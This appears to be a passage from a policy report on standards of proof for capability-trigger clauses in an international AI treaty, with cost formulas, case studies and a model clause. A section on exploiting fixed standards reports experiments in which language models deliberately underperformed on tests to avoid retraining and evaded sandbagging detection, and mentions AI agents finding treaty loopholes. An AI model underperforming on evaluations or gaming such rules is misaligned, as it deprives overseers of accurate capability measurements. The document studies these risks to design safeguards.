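Once the text specifies the measurement, a drafter can derive the standard from the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the system has crossed the threshold. The expected cost of halting by mistake is (1 − p) × C(needless halt), and the expected cost of continuing by mistake is p × C(missed trigger). Halting is therefore cheaper when p exceeds C(needless halt) / (C(needless halt) + C(missed trigger)). Suppose a needless halt would waste $10 billion in idle computers and delayed products, and a missed trigger would do $30 billion of harm on average. The standard would then be 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%, so Sol's 30% would be enough for a halt even with cheating counted as failure.

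The formula also shows how bad a needless halt must be, relative to a missed trigger, to justify each standard. A 50% standard is justified if the two are equally bad, a 73% standard only if a needless halt is about 2.7 times as bad, and a 90% standard only if it is nine times as bad. A government that wants proof beyond reasonable doubt for a halt should be prepared to defend that nine-to-one ratio, which looks hard to do for an ability like making a pandemic pathogen.

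It is easier to defend for a trigger like the 16-hour horizon, which is only a sign of danger. Completing long software tasks hurts nobody in itself, and a missed trigger might do no harm if evaluators test the system again a month later. Suppose a missed trigger had a one in ten chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster. Its expected cost would be $10 billion, the same as the needless halt, and the formula would give 50%. A drafter who put the chance at one in a hundred would get 91%.

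Nobody knows these probabilities well, so the formula can't settle the argument between governments, but it does focus that argument on the right question. The parties should agree on the ratio when they negotiate the treaty and write the resulting standard into the text. If the Secretariat had to redo the calculation for each finding, developers and their critics would dispute the cost estimates every time, and the required certainty would change with each new forecast.

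### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

AI developers often apply a much lower standard to their own systems. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities. The company had reached this view the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

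OpenAI immediately expanded its safety testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, after more tests, the company believed Astra met it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a suitably equipped Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with little human direction.

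OpenAI therefore acted 25 days before it was ready to state that Astra had the ability. If it had waited for a finding on the balance of probabilities, the insecure activities might have continued for most of August. By the company's own account the suspicion was right, but one correct warning does not show how often such warnings are false.

Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections. It had not determined that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it added the protections because it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. Unlike OpenAI with Astra, it left the question open when it released the model.

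"Cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof. Unclear evidence is enough to trigger the duty, and the developer can avoid it only by showing that the ability is absent. The phrase also leaves unstated how sure someone must be to rule something out, which is itself a standard of proof.

In the time-horizon example, suppose the Secretariat may rule out a horizon above 16 hours only when it is 95% sure. With the same proportional uncertainty as for Sol, it could clear a system only if it measured a horizon below about 5.5 hours. Cotra gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest horizon METR had measured when she made her forecasts in January 2026. This clause would have halted training over nearly every stronger system since, although the limit written in the treaty would be 16 hours. If 90% were enough, the cut-off would rise only to about seven hours.

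Better tests would be of limited help, because tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The institute stressed that its results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same test, which is some evidence that it lacks the skill, but not enough for someone who must be sure.

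Still, evaluators can sometimes rule out an ability without measuring it precisely. METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol but was willing to say that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold was so far above Sol's apparent abilities that a rough judgment was enough. A "cannot rule out" standard is therefore workable for a threshold well beyond current systems, but it would trigger a halt almost automatically once systems came close.

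The standard has one clear advantage when a developer controls the evidence. METR spent August to October 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Naam describes Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as AI doubling the company's pace. The method used for Sol gives about a 40% chance that the pace has at least doubled, or nearer 20% if only the share due to AI counts.

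On those figures, a body applying the balance of probabilities would not find the threshold crossed, but one applying "cannot rule out" would have to act. Informed people already disagree about whether it has been crossed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra's view that the threshold "has already been crossed". METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, and METR warns that the index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

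METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so readers cannot check the assessment for themselves. If a treaty required proof on the balance of probabilities, a developer that withheld such evidence from the Secretariat would make a halt less likely. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, withholding it would make a halt more likely, so the developer would have a reason to share it. The nuclear inspectors' "not able to verify" rule works in the same way.

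The evaluators must also be responsible for deciding whether a system meets the treaty's trigger. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it collected evidence about the model's research abilities but did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. That arrangement is reasonable for voluntary testing, but under a "cannot rule out" clause, nobody would have the authority to clear a system.

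Developers can adopt such a low standard because they choose what follows from it. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November assessment that both new models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released them with stronger safeguards and continued work on the Astra line. Under the treaty clause, the consequence would be a general halt.

"Cannot rule out" therefore suits duties that apply only to the tested system, such as securing the model against theft, limiting its use inside the company and handing it over for more tests. In a tiered clause, the Secretariat could impose those duties at once and then have a fixed time to decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether to order the general halt. OpenAI, with full access to its own model, took 25 days to get from one level of certainty to the other. An outside body would probably need longer, since METR allows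 at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation even when nobody disputes the result.

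## How fixed and open standards can be exploited

A halt could cost a company billions of dollars and cause its government to lose ground to a rival. Both will look for weaknesses in the trigger clause, as will competitors who hope to catch up during a halt. If the treaty states how much evidence a halt needs, honest developers can plan around that standard, but dishonest ones can try to keep the evidence against them just below it. If the treaty leaves the standard open, developers can't target it as precisely, but any party can dispute how much evidence is enough once a case has begun.

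### When to settle the content of a law

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between fixed and open standards as a question of cost. Under a "rule", such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide what the law requires before anyone acts. Under a "standard", such as a ban on reckless driving, a judge decides afterwards. "Fixed" and "open" are clearer terms here, because a treaty that names a standard of proof is using a rule in Kaplow's sense.

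A fixed law takes more work to write than an open one. But under an open law, everyone who wants to obey must guess what a judge will decide, and the judge must then work out the answer. Fixed law therefore usually takes less work overall for conduct that happens often and in similar ways, while open law takes less for conduct that is rare and varied.

A fixed standard may be worth negotiating even if a capability trigger leads to a halt only once in a decade, because every large developer and its investors would have to estimate the risk of a halt before each big training run. If negotiators spent an extra $20 million agreeing on a fixed standard, and 20 developers would otherwise each spend $1 million a year on advice about an open one, the fixed standard would pay for itself within a year.

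Lawyers' fees are also small compared with the harm that a delay could cause. In the earlier example of the costs of error, a missed trigger did $30 billion of harm on average. If an argument about the standard delayed a justified halt long enough to cause 1% of that harm, the delay would cost $300 million. A badly chosen fixed standard could cost even more, because it would affect every finding until the parties amended it.

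Fast-changing technology, the usual reason to leave a law open, is a stronger reason to leave the tests open than to leave the standard of proof open. METR replaced its June tasks by November, whereas "more likely than not" will mean the same thing in ten years. The relative harm of false alarms and missed dangers may change, for example if systems become much more dangerous than the negotiators expected, but a scheduled review every few years could deal with that.

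Open standards also work better in some institutions than in others. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes vague rules with a strong court as a common and effective response to uncertainty. Its example is the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law, where the courts decided what the ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" meant. International bodies rarely have that kind of authority, so the states that a vague norm is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves. A trigger used once a decade would also produce too few cases to build up precedent.

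Precision can weaken a rule. As Abbott and colleagues point out, "drive slowly" may slow drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour more than a limit of 55 would. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it could not rule out a critical ability, but under a treaty that set the standard at a balance of probabilities, another company might treat a probability below 50% as permission to carry on.

The founders of the European Economic Community used both approaches in their competition law. They banned price-fixing by name, and also banned agreements that distort competition in general, because they could not foresee every abuse. An AI treaty could likewise fix the standard of proof for the abilities it lists and let the Secretariat choose the standard, within limits, for abilities its drafters did not foresee.

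### Ways to exploit a fixed standard

Developers can prevent a demanding standard of proof from being met by keeping the evidence poor. In the invented trial used earlier, a system crosses the threshold if at least 30% of novices can complete a stand-in task. The table shows what share of the novices in the trial would have to succeed before the Secretariat could order a halt, assuming the Secretariat knows nothing else about the system.

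| Certainty needed for a halt | 22 novices (standard error 10 points) | 90 novices (5 points) | 560 novices (2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.8% | 27.4% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 75% | 36.7% | 33.4% | 31.3% |
| 90% | 42.8% | 36.4% | 32.6% |

If a halt requires 75% certainty, a system that scores 35% avoids one after a small trial but not after either of the larger ones, so its developer gains from keeping the trial small. With a 50% standard, trial size doesn't affect the score needed for a halt, and below 50% a small trial makes a halt easier. This is a reason, separate from the consequences of error, to set the standard no higher than the balance of probabilities. If the standard is higher, the test protocol should specify a minimum number of participants, so that a smaller trial counts as unfinished.

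Developers could also repeat a trial until they got a result they liked. Suppose that 40% of all novices could complete the task with the system's help, well above the threshold. A trial with 22 participants would still produce a result below the 36.7% mark about 37% of the time. A developer that ran three such trials and submitted only the lowest result would have about a 75% chance of avoiding a halt. The remedy is to register every trial before it starts and count all the results.

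Limiting evaluators' access has a similar effect. The usual remedy is an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party because it withheld evidence it controls. That inference is weak when the developer may not know what testing would show either. Anti-doping rules offer a simpler solution. An athlete who refuses to give a sample commits a violation by refusing, so nobody has to infer that the sample contained a drug. A treaty could similarly suspend work on any system that its developer will not let evaluators test, without any finding about the system's abilities.

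Some developers will refuse inspection for honest reasons, since inspectors could leak trade or military secrets. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on making AI agents obey international agreements, notes that this conflict between transparency and security has undercut arms-control agreements. The consequence of refusing should therefore apply only after a developer has also turned down a reasonable way to protect its secrets, such as testing on its own premises.

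A developer that can't keep evaluators out can still dispute their method. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 11 hours to 71 when METR changed how it counted cheating, and a developer facing that choice would argue for the lower figure. Negotiators can prevent much of this by fixing the scoring rules in a protocol and requiring developers to object before testing starts. A developer that didn't object in time could later challenge its score only for mistakes in following the protocol.

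Developers can prepare for a fixed protocol. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the standard emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on real roads. A treaty could fix the scoring and the size of a trial but keep the tasks secret and let evaluators add their own tests.

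An AI system might also underperform without its developer's help. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and documents explaining that developers would remove the models' arithmetic ability if they scored well. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately did worse. The set-up was artificial, but it closely resembled a capability trigger because a system could avoid the consequence of a good result by failing.

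Evaluators cannot reliably detect when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a project of the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform. Another team could not reliably tell which ones were holding back. A little training on a correct example consistently restored the full performance of those models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it is a poor way to identify underperformance, but it is a good way to measure ability. A protocol could require such training before the final test and use the resulting score.

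Researchers had trained those models to hold back, so the exercise doesn't show how often systems would do so on their own, but it does show that a low score is weak evidence of safety. Under a fixed standard, that uncertainty benefits the developer unless the protocol specifies how to treat it.

*Treaty-Following AI* also raises the possibility that AI agents working for a government will find and use loopholes even if nobody tells them to. The article proposes agents that refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. Such an agent could still keep a trial small to avoid a finding, because a small trial violates nothing. Many tax systems deal with a similar problem through a general rule against arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. A duty not to arrange training or testing to avoid a finding would give the agent grounds to refuse, though someone would have to prove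 the purpose.

A government that cannot dispute a finding may leave the treaty. Abbott and colleagues quote a clause, common in arms-control treaties, that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993, weeks after inspectors had demanded access to the suspected waste sites and before the IAEA's Board made its finding. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. An AI treaty needs a notice period longer than the time allowed for a trigger finding, with every duty continuing until the period ends.

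### Ways to exploit an open standard

If the treaty sets no standard of proof, a developer or its government can begin by disputing how much proof the Secretariat needs, much as Russia and Ukraine disputed the standard for their case. Such a dispute costs less than leaving a data centre idle, and a company may need only a few months of delay to finish a training run.

International courts work slowly even when the standard of proof is familiar. South Africa brought its genocide case against Israel in December 2023, and Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) gives May 2029 as the deadline for Israel's last written pleading. A secretariat would act faster, but its decision might still be appealed to a court.

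Time limits are the obvious remedy for delay, provided the treaty also states what happens when they expire. If the halt lapses at the deadline without a decision, the developer will delay. If a halt begins automatically, a rival government has a reason to obstruct the Secretariat's work. A milder default, keeping the tested system suspended while other companies continue training, would avoid most of this because neither side would gain everything it wants from delay.

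Governments can also put pressure on the person who decides. In April 2002, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 48 to seven, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its Director-General, José Bustani. The United States, which had led the campaign against him, accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said he was removed for trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, at a time when the United States was considering an invasion. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get the job back.

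No wording about proof would have kept Bustani in his job, and a secretariat head needs secure tenure whichever standard applies. But an open standard lets a government apply pressure more quietly. It need only persuade the director that a halt is grave enough to require 75% certainty instead of 50%, and the director can give way without misstating any evidence. If the treaty set the standard at 50%, the director would have to claim that the evidence was weaker than it was, and the staff who ran the tests could contradict that.

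A body that weighs the cost of a halt when setting its standard of proof can be manipulated in another way. Developers know their own costs far better than the Secretariat does, and each would gain from exaggerating them, while its rivals would gain from understating them. If the treaty fixes the standard, the parties have that argument only once, during the negotiation.

A decision-maker may bend the standard without outside pressure. Psychologists have found that people tend to interpret evidence in favour of the conclusion they prefer. In *Adjusting Legal Standards*, Lavie, Ganor and Feldman expect people to treat legal thresholds the same way, so that someone who wants the claimant to win will think the claimant needed less proof. An official who dreaded ordering a halt could accept that there was a 66% chance that a system had crossed the threshold and sincerely conclude that such a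 drastic step required 75%.

A ban on changing the standard during a case prevents the simplest version of this. Article 51 of the Rome Statute similarly forbids applying amended rules of procedure retroactively to the detriment of a suspect. A trigger finding involves no suspect to protect, so the ban should cover both raising and lowering the standard. It should start when the Secretariat selects a system for testing, because if it started only at the formal finding, officials could change the standard after seeing the scores.

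### Whether stated standards change decisions

A ban on changing the words of a standard does little if decision-makers can change what they mean by them. Conklin's *Reasonable Doubt Ratcheting* describes jurors demanding more certainty before convicting a defendant they sympathise with and less for one they don't, although the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for both.

The phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" leaves plenty of room for adjustment. Dhami et al. trace its usual reading, about 90% certainty, to the English jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. They report that some judges and mock jurors put it near 90% or higher, but others put it much lower. In *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, the numbers American judges gave had no significant relationship to how long they had served, so experience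 on the bench may not help much.

In a 1985 paper, *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof*, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether numbers would work better than verbal definitions. They asked mock jurors to decide civil cases under preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some jurors received legal definitions, and others a probability of 51%, 71% or 91%. Verdicts for the plaintiff became rarer as the standard rose only among jurors given numbers. According to Kagehiro's later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, definitions combining the legal wording with a number also worked.

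The paper is the best evidence for writing a number into a trigger clause, but it shows only that numbers moved verdicts in the right direction overall. It does not show that each juror applied the number correctly, and later studies raise doubts about that.

McKinlay (2017), in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, tested whether adding the figure of 51% to "more probable than not" led to more correct verdicts. The study gave 67 law students an online mock trial in which the evidence made the defendant's liability 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely. According to its subtitle, probabilistic evidence "still defies correct liability assignment". Lariviere's (2015) master's thesis, *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, reports a similar failure among people who had precise instructions and unambiguous evidence, and describes them as setting the civil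 standard aside.

These mistakes may come from a reluctance to hold a particular person responsible on statistics alone. If 70% of the buses in a town belong to one company, many people will not make that company pay for an accident caused by an unidentified bus, even though it is probably responsible. Officials may find it easier to act on a bare probability when making a trigger finding, because it does not assign blame. Nobody appears to have tested this with decisions about AI systems.

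*Determinations of mental retardation* probably reports the closest experiment to a trigger finding. In it, 139 undergraduates read a transcript and decided whether a defendant had an intellectual disability, which rules out a death sentence in the United States. Like a trigger finding, their decision concerned what was true, not whether someone had done wrong. Both the standard of proof and the use of numbers significantly affected the answers. This suggests that a stated standard can matter in such findings, although students reading one transcript differ greatly from a technical secretariat.

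McKinlay's figures could also cause a problem for drafters. Evidence that makes a claim 50.01% likely satisfies "more probable than not" but falls short of 51%, so a clause that used both would contradict itself in a close case. Writing "more than 50%" instead of "51%" avoids the problem.

A secretariat could calculate the probability by a published method and compare it with the number in the treaty, which no jury does. Officials would then have to bend the calculation to reach the answer they wanted, and outsiders could check that calculation. But all the argument would move to the method, which in Sol's case mattered more than the choice of standard.

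### The Bemba appeal

Professional judges can also disagree when they apply a written standard of proof. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, led a militia whose soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In March 2016, three trial judges at the International Criminal Court unanimously convicted him, as the commander, of failing to prevent or punish those crimes. They sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018, the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

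Article 66 of the Rome Statute required all eight judges in the Bemba case to apply proof beyond reasonable doubt. Five of them, the three trial judges and two of the five appeal judges, would have held Bemba guilty, but he was acquitted because the other three were the majority on appeal. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country and had erred in assessing the measures he took. They also held that the conviction covered acts outside the charges.

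Much of the disagreement concerned the standard of review, which the Statute does not specify. Earlier appeal judgments had generally left a factual finding alone if a reasonable trial court could have made it. The majority held that appeal judges must overturn findings that can reasonably be called into doubt. The dissenters objected that this departed from the court's established approach, and they would have upheld the conviction. Although the Statute fixed the standard of proof, the outcome depended partly on the standard of review it had left open.

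The Bemba appeal is therefore weaker evidence against writing down a standard of proof than the close vote suggests. The International Criminal Court had a written test in Article 58 for correcting its mistake over Omar al-Bashir, but it had no equivalent text on deference in the Bemba case. The International Court of Justice's nine-to-six split over Myanmar is harder to dismiss, because those judges disagreed about what the evidence proved.

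The treaty should therefore fix the standard of review for a trigger clause as well as the standard of proof. Otherwise a developer that lost before the Secretariat could ask a court for a stricter review, which would in effect raise the standard of proof. The treaty could limit review to whether the Secretariat followed the protocol, counted every registered trial and calculated the probability correctly. This would make it harder for judges to substitute their own view of the evidence, but also harder for them to correct a protocol that measured the wrong thing.

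## Writing the clause, with existing drafts and a model text

Researchers have written treaty articles that would limit or stop AI training. Most of these drafts define computing power carefully but let whoever applies the treaty decide how strong the evidence must be. The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, is clearer about who has to prove what.

### What the treaty drafts say about proof

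The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times that upper limit.

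The drafters would have preferred to limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Computing power is easier to define and measure, so a cap on it leaves less room for disputes about evidence. Article II of the draft defines twenty terms, including "training run" and the unit for measuring chips, but not what counts as good evidence.

The draft does need such a term, because other articles depend on judgement. Article IV contains something close to a capability trigger. If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the coalition's technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The draft does not specify how worrying the signs must be or how sure the body must be of them, and it does not require the body to act.

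Under Article III, the United States and China are initially the only members of the Executive Council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. China could therefore block a pause of a Chinese run. Before a run starts, however, inspectors from either country can withhold approval without evidence. This would make it much easier to prevent a rival's run than to pause one that had begun to look dangerous.

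Article X allows an inspection of a suspected site based on "credible information" if the Council agrees by consensus. Under Article XI, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to clarify the matter, after which the Council may be asked to decide whether there was a violation. The article sets no standard of proof for that decision, and the consensus rule would let either country block a finding against itself.

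Article XII goes much further. Any party may take "protective actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, where there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Article II makes this standard easier to meet, because unauthorised development that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. The draft gives the accused no way to rebut this assumption, so the attacking state needs credible evidence only that unauthorised development exceeded the limits.

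Almost the same phrase therefore covers a visit by inspectors and an airstrike, whereas the Rome Statute requires more proof as the consequences grow. Under the draft, protective actions must also be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and outside emergencies a state must first try measures such as sanctions. The state must publish a statement of the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. But the statement does not have to include the evidence, which other governments would most want to see.

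MIRI would presumably answer that weak evidence should be enough because missing a superintelligence project could kill everyone. The formula from the worked example supports a low standard if that is the danger. But the formula also includes the harm from a mistake, and a mistaken strike on another nuclear power's data centre could start a war.

A second version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This version replaces the two-country council with one of 15 members, which decides most matters by majority. A proposed training run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. Once chips are in use, doubt counts against their owner, who must switch them off if the agency cannot get "sufficient assurance" that they are not doing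 prohibited work. The writers acknowledge that they are not experts in international law.

In the full draft described in MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, Article XIII has the technical body use tests of finished models to help decide whether to change the computing limits. A dangerous result could therefore lead to a lower cap for everyone, but no article specifies how strong the result must be.

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend gives a model's abilities a larger role. A computing threshold only selects the models that need an audit, and AI safety institutes examine those models during development. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and governments must pause its development if the institutes "determine" that it does.

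These two sentences do not settle whether development may continue when an institute is unsure. An institute that thinks an unacceptable risk is 30% likely is not convinced that the model is safe, but it has hardly determined that the model is dangerous. The proposal also relies on a network of institutes without explaining what happens if the British one is convinced that a model is safe and the American one is not.

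The oldest of these drafts sets a standard of proof for lifting restrictions but none for imposing them. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on systems above 10²⁴ operations and regulation above 10²¹. The future international agency could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty would also ban human-level AI regardless of computing power, but no article specifies who decides whether a system has reached that level. Governments would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

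| Text | What starts the duty or power | Words about evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, training ban | Computing power | None | National authorities and the technical body |
| MIRI draft, pause | Capability or behaviour | Monitoring "indicates" something "worrisome" | The technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| MIRI draft, inspection | Suspected conduct | "Credible information" | The Council, by consensus |
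| MIRI draft, protective actions | Suspected conduct, partly presumed from computing power | "Credible evidence" | Any party, with review afterwards |
| Conditional treaty | Computing power for the audit, risk for the pause | "Convinced" and "determine" | AI safety institutes |
| Miotti's treaty | Computing power, plus a ban on human-level AI | "Compelling evidence", only for lifting the cap | An agency that does not yet exist |

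### How the EU AI Act divides the burden

In the MIRI draft, using too much computing power is itself the violation, whereas the *EU AI Act* treats it as evidence of what a model can do. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators therefore don't have to prove the capabilities of each model above that threshold.

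Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after a model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. According to Recital 112, part of the Act's introductory explanation, developers allocate computing power well in advance. They can therefore predict that the duty will apply, which they could not do if it depended only on a test of the finished model.

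The developer's notification may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. Article 52 requires the Commission to reject these arguments if it finds them insufficient and the developer has not shown that the model lacks such risks. The developer therefore loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The presumption does not apply to a model below 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can still designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but it must justify the decision using the criteria in an annex to the Act.

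A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52*. This stops a company from making repeated requests on the same grounds.

The Act is clear about the burden of proof but less clear about the standard. It requires a developer's claims to be "sufficiently substantiated", but does not specify whether the Commission must be 51% or 90% sure that they are right. That uncertainty is tolerable because the consequences are moderate. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, but they may continue training.

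The same presumption would be far too broad as a trigger for a halt. MIRI's summary cites an estimate that about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, and many of them are harmless by current standards. The presumption would work better for choosing which systems evaluators must test.

### A model clause in ten paragraphs

The following clause is an illustration, and no government or institute has proposed it. It uses a tiered standard, and each paragraph comes with the reasons for its wording.

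> 1. The Technical Secretariat shall decide whether an AI system has crossed a threshold listed in Annex A. The duties in this Article begin when the Secretariat publishes its finding.

As in the nuclear safeguards agreements, one body makes the finding, and a state that kept training during a halt cannot reopen that finding in court. Having one body also avoids a problem in the conditional treaty, under which several institutes could reach different conclusions.

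> 2. The Secretariat shall follow the tests, scoring rules and method for calculating probabilities in Annex A. It shall register each test before starting it and count the result of every registered test. It may weigh other evidence, but shall publish the probability with and without that evidence. A developer may object to the protocol only before testing begins.

Anti-doping laboratories similarly follow a common procedure, so that hearings do not have to re-examine the chemistry each time. Registration and fixed scoring rules guard against repeated trials and disputes over cheating. But the Secretariat needs some freedom to look beyond its own tests, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing the figures reached with and without that freedom lets outsiders see how much it changed the result.

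> 3. Each Party shall ensure that developers hand over for testing every system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. No prior evidence about the system's abilities is necessary. To have a smaller system tested, the Secretariat needs a credible allegation with some substance.

The figure comes from the AI Act, and the standard for smaller systems comes from the duty to investigate terrorism financing in *Ukraine v. Russia*. Testing large systems without requiring prior evidence answers President Donoghue's objection in that case.

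The figure will need regular changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If so, a system that needed 10²⁵ operations in one year would need only about 10²⁴ two years later, and would no longer be tested automatically. A drafter could therefore move the figure to the annex, which is easier to amend.

> 4. If the Secretariat has reasonable grounds to suspect (a probability of at least 25%) that a system has crossed a threshold, the developer shall stop training that system and stop using it to build others for up to 60 days. The Secretariat shall retest the system during that time.

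The phrase comes from the duty to freeze suspicious funds, and the short suspension resembles the one that follows a positive doping test. The 25% figure comes from the earlier example in which a missed trigger did three times as much harm as a needless halt. American judges equate "reasonable suspicion" with a 42% probability on average, so if the clause contained only the phrase and not the figure, the Secretariat's staff might require a much higher probability than the negotiators intended.

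The short halt under this clause affects one developer. A "cannot rule out" standard would catch more of the dangerous systems, but it would make suspension a routine part of building a large system.

> 5. If the Secretariat finds it more likely than not that a system has crossed a threshold, meaning a probability above 50%, each Party shall halt all training above 10²⁶ operations on its territory. The halt ends after 200 days unless the Secretariat finds, by the same standard, that the safeguards in Annex B are still missing. The Council may end the halt earlier by a vote of two thirds of all its members.

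The 200 days come from the World Trade Organization's rules on emergency tariffs. The two-thirds vote required to end the halt is based on the reversed vote in the Iran deal. It prevents one country from cancelling a finding about its own company, which the MIRI draft would allow.

The reference to safeguards is necessary because a trained system does not lose a dangerous ability over time, so a halt that lasted as long as the ability did would never end. Annex B could instead require measures that make the ability less dangerous, such as protecting the model from theft or defending the computer networks it could attack.

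Other proposals for ending a halt rely on agreement among experts. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including years of success in solving safety problems and an established consensus that the methods work. A version of their paper for a 2026 conference cites a public statement that would prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Like a vote, a consensus rule measures how many scientists agree but not how sure each one is. It may still suit superintelligence, which nobody can test safely in advance, but it would be a slow way to end a 200-day halt.

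A drafter could make Annex B more precise with numerical thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues point to the US nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor should have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Even with a threshold like this, someone must decide how sure to be that a developer has met it, and the clause applies the 50% standard to that question too.

> 6. A court or the Council shall find that a Party broke a halt only on convincing evidence, meaning a probability of at least 75%. It shall accept the Secretariat's published finding as proof that the halt was in force.

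"Convincing" is the standard from *Ukraine v. Russia*, and 75% is close to the 73% that American judges gave for clear and convincing evidence. Without this paragraph, an accused state could ask for the "fully conclusive" evidence required in the genocide cases. Under the paragraph's second sentence, the accuser has to prove only that the training took place.

> 7. If a developer withholds a system or records from the Secretariat and has refused a reasonable way to protect its secrets, it shall suspend work on that system until it cooperates. If a Party withholds evidence about training during a halt, a court or the Council may infer that the training continued. Neither rule applies where someone outside the control of the developer and the Party caused the failure.

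The first sentence works like the anti-doping rule on refused samples and establishes nothing about the system. The second is a true adverse inference, which is fair because a government can find out whether a data centre on its territory was running. The last sentence protects a developer whose evaluators lose their data to a rival's hackers.

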